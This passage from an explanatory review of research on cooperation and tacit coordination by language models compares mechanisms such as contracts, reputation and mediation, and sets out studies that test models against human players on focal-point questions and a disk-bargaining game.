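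| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts were therefore the best mechanism in *CoopEval* and the weakest in Cobben and colleagues' stories. The games, models and instructions all differ, but the most likely reason is that *CoopEval*'s contracts reward the player who cooperates, while the promises in the stories bind only the other side, so the model's player can still gain by defecting.

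Contracts raised total welfare, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

Reputation did badly even though it can make cooperation an equilibrium. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, which defeats the purpose of keeping records. Giving them more of the partner's history made the results slightly worse.

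Kundu and colleagues told pairs of models how similar they were, using scores from existing tests, without changing the payoffs. The same pairs mostly cooperated or almost never cooperated, depending on which test the scores came from. The models recovered about 72% of the gain from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the scores came from a test of moral judgement, but about 2% when they came from a difficult academic exam, where the models' answers differed much more.

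### Matching without talking

In Coordination, both players want to match and don't mind which option they match on, so they need a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. In one of Cobben and colleagues' stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between two equally good standards called Alpha and Beta. It picked Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the text, and expected the other side to reason the same way. This works only if both sides see the options in the same order, and in the option-order test described earlier, shuffling the options led to fewer matches.

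*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier asked about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants simply picked an answer, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to match a partner. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

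The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the probability is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). For ten players who split 7 to 3, it is (42 + 6)/90, or 0.53. Multiplying by the number of options puts random choice at about 1, which makes scores comparable between questions with different numbers of options.

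When asked only to pick an option, the models chose the same one more often than people did. This difference shrank when the task was to match each other's choices. The models then did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle while people used a wider range of cues. The models' higher agreement in the picking task is less impressive than it seems, because people had no reason to agree in that task and models with similar training may make the same choices by default.

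More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning effort, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. Models did match or outperform the human participants when asked for the option most culturally relevant to people. Asking for the option that stood out most to people made little difference.

Aharon and colleagues also used a bargaining game in which players benefit from agreeing but have competing interests. For each of several disks, two players each choose which of them should get it. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. When paired with students' recorded choices, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and the students averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but the students averaged only 18.8.

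The larger model scored modestly higher when told to be cooperative than when told to be greedy, averaging 29.1 points compared with 27.3. The students also earned more with the cooperative version, 32.9 points compared with 31.5. Claiming a disk that the other player also claims leaves both worse off, so in this game a player who gives way on the right disks can end up with more.
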